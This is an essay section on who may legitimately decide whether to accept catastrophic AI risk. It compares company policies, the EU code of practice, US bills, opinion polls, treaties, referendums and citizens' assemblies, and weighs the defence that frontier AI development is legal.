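OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, before they continue any large reinforcement learning run, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case would have to show that the risk is below some level, and OpenAI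 hasn't said what probability of catastrophe would be too high.

Public officials have some power over OpenAI. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit's board could halt a release. Both attorneys general are elected and can try to enforce the agreement, but neither they nor the voters decide how much danger is acceptable.

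### Laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. A developer that signs it must say in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk, usually based on what a model can do, and leave a margin for error. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

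The code requires developers to set risk limits and keep to them, but it lets developers propose those limits and doesn't specify a maximum probability of catastrophe. The Commission can challenge the proposed limits. Under the Act's timetable, since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. The Commission, which the elected European Parliament can dismiss, therefore has some power to refuse the risk. But keeping a model off the European market wouldn't protect Europeans if the model escaped from a data centre outside Europe.

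Williams and Freund write that companies' own policies served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept its own Preparedness Framework as the basis for defining the most serious risks. Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty makes it harder to break, but the company still chose the limit.

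Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would change that. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar as saying that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". That is an exaggeration, since companies release most software without asking anyone, but it's true of the most dangerous industries. American aviation regulators, not aircraft makers, decided that a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

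The two lawmakers' Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before release. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and some current employees of AI companies support the bill.

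The bill comes closest to meeting the conditions, at least for Americans, since it would give elected lawmakers and a public agency the power to refuse, but its definitions are a weakness. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale arguably do that, and voters who support banning a future danger may not want to ban those models.

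Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The requirement that the risk be imminent might exclude much of the danger that worries Anthropic's own staff, since a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade may not qualify.

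The bill fits poorly with Anthropic's policy, which says the best approach is probably for third parties to judge whether every developer's safety arguments are adequate. Perhaps Anthropic thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. But the public has much less control under a law that makes the government prove danger than under one that makes the developer prove safety.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Who else can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
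|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Version 3.4 took effect in July |
| OpenAI's reviews | OpenAI | Safety committee of the nonprofit's board | In use |
| EU code of practice | Each developer that signs | The European Commission, within the EU | In use, with enforcement powers since August |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and a new department | Courts, if a prosecutor brings a case | Not law |
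| Anthropic's bill | Mainly the developer | A court, at the government's request | Draft; Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws |

The Sanders and Casar bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, which Republicans control. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

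### What developers say about their own authority

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one," Amodei replied. "Honestly, no one." He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason he had always supported regulation.

OpenAI has made similar concessions for years. In 2023, its *Governance of superintelligence* called for people around the world to set limits on AI systems democratically, although the company didn't yet know how they could. OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways to collect public views on how AI systems such as chatbots should behave, a much smaller matter than whether anyone should build superintelligence.

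The company's later statements allow governments a larger role, but also give the company more discretion. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes slowing the whole field as one of several "global decisions". OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, along with voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also described it as "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

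In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes a way to include the public because tech leaders keep saying that "we" must decide AI's future. The word "we" leaves unclear who would decide. When Altman and Brockman write that "we must make deliberate choices", they could mean OpenAI, the industry, Americans or humanity, and each would probably choose differently.

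Admitting a lack of authority is better than claiming authority, and Amodei can't pass a law by himself. But a company that supports regulation still doesn't have the permission that regulation would have given it. Its defence is stronger if it asks for rules that would let somebody refuse its most important projects.

### Whom the public would choose

A March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 5 percent of Americans thought people or organisations representing their interests were leading AI development. Forty-seven percent said the leaders did not represent them, and 46 percent didn't know enough to say. The 5 percent figure hadn't changed in a year, but the share who felt unrepresented had risen by ten points as fewer people said they didn't know. Seventy-four percent thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI.

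Most American voters want some part of government to oversee AI, though they disagree about which part. In Balara's account of a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28 percent of voters chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry was the most popular single choice, but the three government options add up to 61 percent. Six months later, the AI Policy Institute offered a simpler choice and found similar support for government, with 62 percent preferring safety standards led by government and 24 percent preferring standards led by companies.

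When Bryson Gillette asked people who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth, though respondents who knew least about what AI could do put them first.

Scientists can estimate the danger better than most politicians, but voters can't remove scientists from their posts. Respondents may have wanted scientists out of distrust for both politicians and companies. An elected body could respect that preference by letting scientists estimate the risk and then deciding itself whether to accept it.

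### Legislatures and treaties

A national legislature meets the conditions fairly well for its own citizens. Voters can replace its members, and it can hold public hearings, forbid a project and later reverse that decision. The US Congress also has power over most of the companies concerned. But it represents about 4 percent of the people those companies expose to a risk of extinction.

That matters much more when Congress permits a risk than when it refuses one. Congress has the right to forbid an American company from doing something dangerous on American soil, but it has no obvious right to accept a 10 percent chance of death on behalf of Nigerians. People abroad could complain if Congress denied them a cure, but their complaint would be weaker because their own governments could still look for one.

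The power to refuse is also not enough if the officials who hold it aren't accountable to the public. China's government requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public. The assessment deals largely with what content the services may produce, and Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who conduct it.

A treaty authorising superintelligence would need far more signatures than one forbidding it. The United States and China could legitimately agree to stop building it, because stopping wouldn't expose anyone else to a new danger. They couldn't legitimately agree to build it together at a 10 percent risk, because the other three-quarters of humanity would have had no part in the agreement.

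Even a treaty that every government signed would be only as accountable to the public as those governments are, and many of them don't hold free elections. States can also withdraw from treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Politics is the more immediate obstacle. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race the US must win. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act that same week.

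### Referendums and citizens' assemblies

In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on the country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 percent voted against it, and the plant never opened. The vote shows that a public can reject an expensive technology even after it is finished, and that a government can accept that decision even when the result is close.

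A referendum gives every voter the same say, but its result can depend on how the question is worded. Polls about AI get very different results depending on whether they offer a slowdown as well as a pause. Asked on the same day "Should companies build AI that could cure most diseases?" and "Should companies build AI that could kill everyone?", voters might approve both or reject both. A world referendum would fit Häggström's condition of majority consent, but no institution exists to run one.

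Citizens' assemblies deal with the information problem better. Organisers choose members by lottery, and the members hear experts, argue with each other and make recommendations, much as the Cambridge panel did. Landemore wants a global assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, starts from rivals' need for assurance that everyone else is slowing down. Outside evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and define the limits they apply.

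They are right about those evaluators. It's less clear that Washington or Beijing would trust a lottery instead, particularly if some members came from countries where disagreeing with the government is dangerous.

The size of an assembly also matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that such bodies have usually had tens or hundreds of members. Suppose 55 percent of people would accept an AI project after hearing the evidence. The number who accept it in a random assembly of 100 has an average of 55 and a standard deviation of

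$$\sqrt{100\times 0.55\times 0.45}\approx 5$$

There is therefore about a 13 percent chance that a majority of the assembly would refuse a project most people would accept. With 1,000 members, the chance falls below 0.1 percent. Americans would fill about four of the seats in a representative global assembly of 100.

A more basic objection is that nobody can vote out the members of an assembly. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that expecting everyone else to accept an assembly's conclusions means expecting them to defer blindly. The members may resemble the public at first, but after weeks of study they know things the public doesn't, and may have changed their minds for reasons nobody else has heard.

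Ireland avoided this by dividing the work. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament examined the proposal, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the change. An AI assembly could similarly draft the conditions for a project and leave the decision to voters or legislatures. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could also set limits in advance for officials who may have to act quickly in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Such a review would be useful after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but not after human extinction.

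### What "strong public buy-in" would mean

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and several other prominent AI researchers signed it.

Requiring both is sensible, because scientists would assess the danger and the public would decide whether to accept it. A company couldn't proceed on public enthusiasm or a favourable safety report alone. But the statement doesn't specify what probability of catastrophe would count as safe, how much support would count as strong, or whether the public is American or global.

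In the survey that Bryson Gillette conducted for the institute that autumn, 64 percent of US adults were "not bought in" to superhuman AI and 16 percent were "bought in". The labels make opposition sound firmer than it was. The "not bought in" group included the 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop such AI, but also people who wanted proof of safety first. Many of those who wanted proof might support the project once they had it.

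Opinion can also change without anyone having made a decision. If an advertising campaign raised support to 70 percent for a month, a developer could treat a poll from that month as permission before people had heard the other side. With a referendum or a vote in parliament, people at least know when the decision will be made and what will follow from it. Public buy-in is better used as a reason to hold such a vote than as a substitute for it.

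### People who cannot vote

After Austrians rejected Zwentendorf, Czechoslovakia began building a nuclear plant at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border. Austrians had no vote on the plant, which started producing electricity in 2000, after the country had split. Under the Espoo Convention, European countries must consult their neighbours about projects that could seriously harm the environment across a border. The neighbours can object but can't veto the project.

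Such consultation would improve on present arrangements for AI, because governments without frontier developers would receive the evidence and could state conditions in public. It would still let the United States impose a risk on everyone else. Austria's complaint is weaker than the one people outside the United States could make about superintelligence, because an accident at Temelín would leave most of the world unharmed.

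Even a world referendum would exclude the roughly 2.4 billion people under 18, who have the most years to lose. In calculations that count years of life, someone with ten years left can accept a much higher risk than someone with sixty. An adult electorate would therefore lean towards launching early if everyone voted in their own interest. Many parents and grandparents would vote with children in mind, but nobody knows how many.

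Future people need someone to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't block them. An AI authority could let a similar official delay a project for further study. The official would have to guess what future people would want, but could fairly safely assume that they would rather not inherit a world that humans no longer control.

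If an AI system permanently disempowered humanity but kept it alive, later generations would live with the result of a decision their ancestors made. They would have a strong complaint even if, as some philosophers think, extinction wrongs no future person because nobody is left to have a complaint.

Even if everyone could vote, a majority would still be accepting the risk for a minority. Those who voted yes would at least run the same risk as those who voted no, which isn't true when a city votes to put a dangerous factory in its poorest district. But the yes voters may gain much more if the project succeeds, so people should be able to enforce any promise to share the benefits.

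Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. A project that might end humanity seems to need at least that level of agreement. A third of voters could then keep everyone waiting for a cure, but only while they had enough votes to block the project.

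### The defence that the work is legal

A developer could reply that none of this is necessary, because people in a free society may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. If legislators think AI is too dangerous, they can ban it. Congress has heard the warnings and hasn't done so, and on this view a company shouldn't overrule Congress by inventing a requirement to get permission.

This is a reasonable defence of most businesses, because courts can usually make a company pay for the harm it causes and legislators can change the law after an accident, but neither would be possible after extinction.

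Congress's failure to legislate is also weak evidence that it has accepted the risk. A bill can fail because legislators are busy, divided or confused, or because they fear losing a race with China. The industry has also tried to influence them. Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. A company that pays to prevent a law can hardly treat the lack of that law as the public's consent. This criticism doesn't apply to a company that campaigns for a strict law and loses, but that company still lacks the public's consent.

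Knowingly running a 10 percent risk of killing everyone may be illegal. Many American states make it a crime to recklessly endanger other people's lives, which usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Hardly anyone would deny that 10 percent is substantial, so a developer's lawyers would have to argue that AI's benefits or the danger from rivals justified the risk. A jury of twelve members of the public would decide whether they were right.
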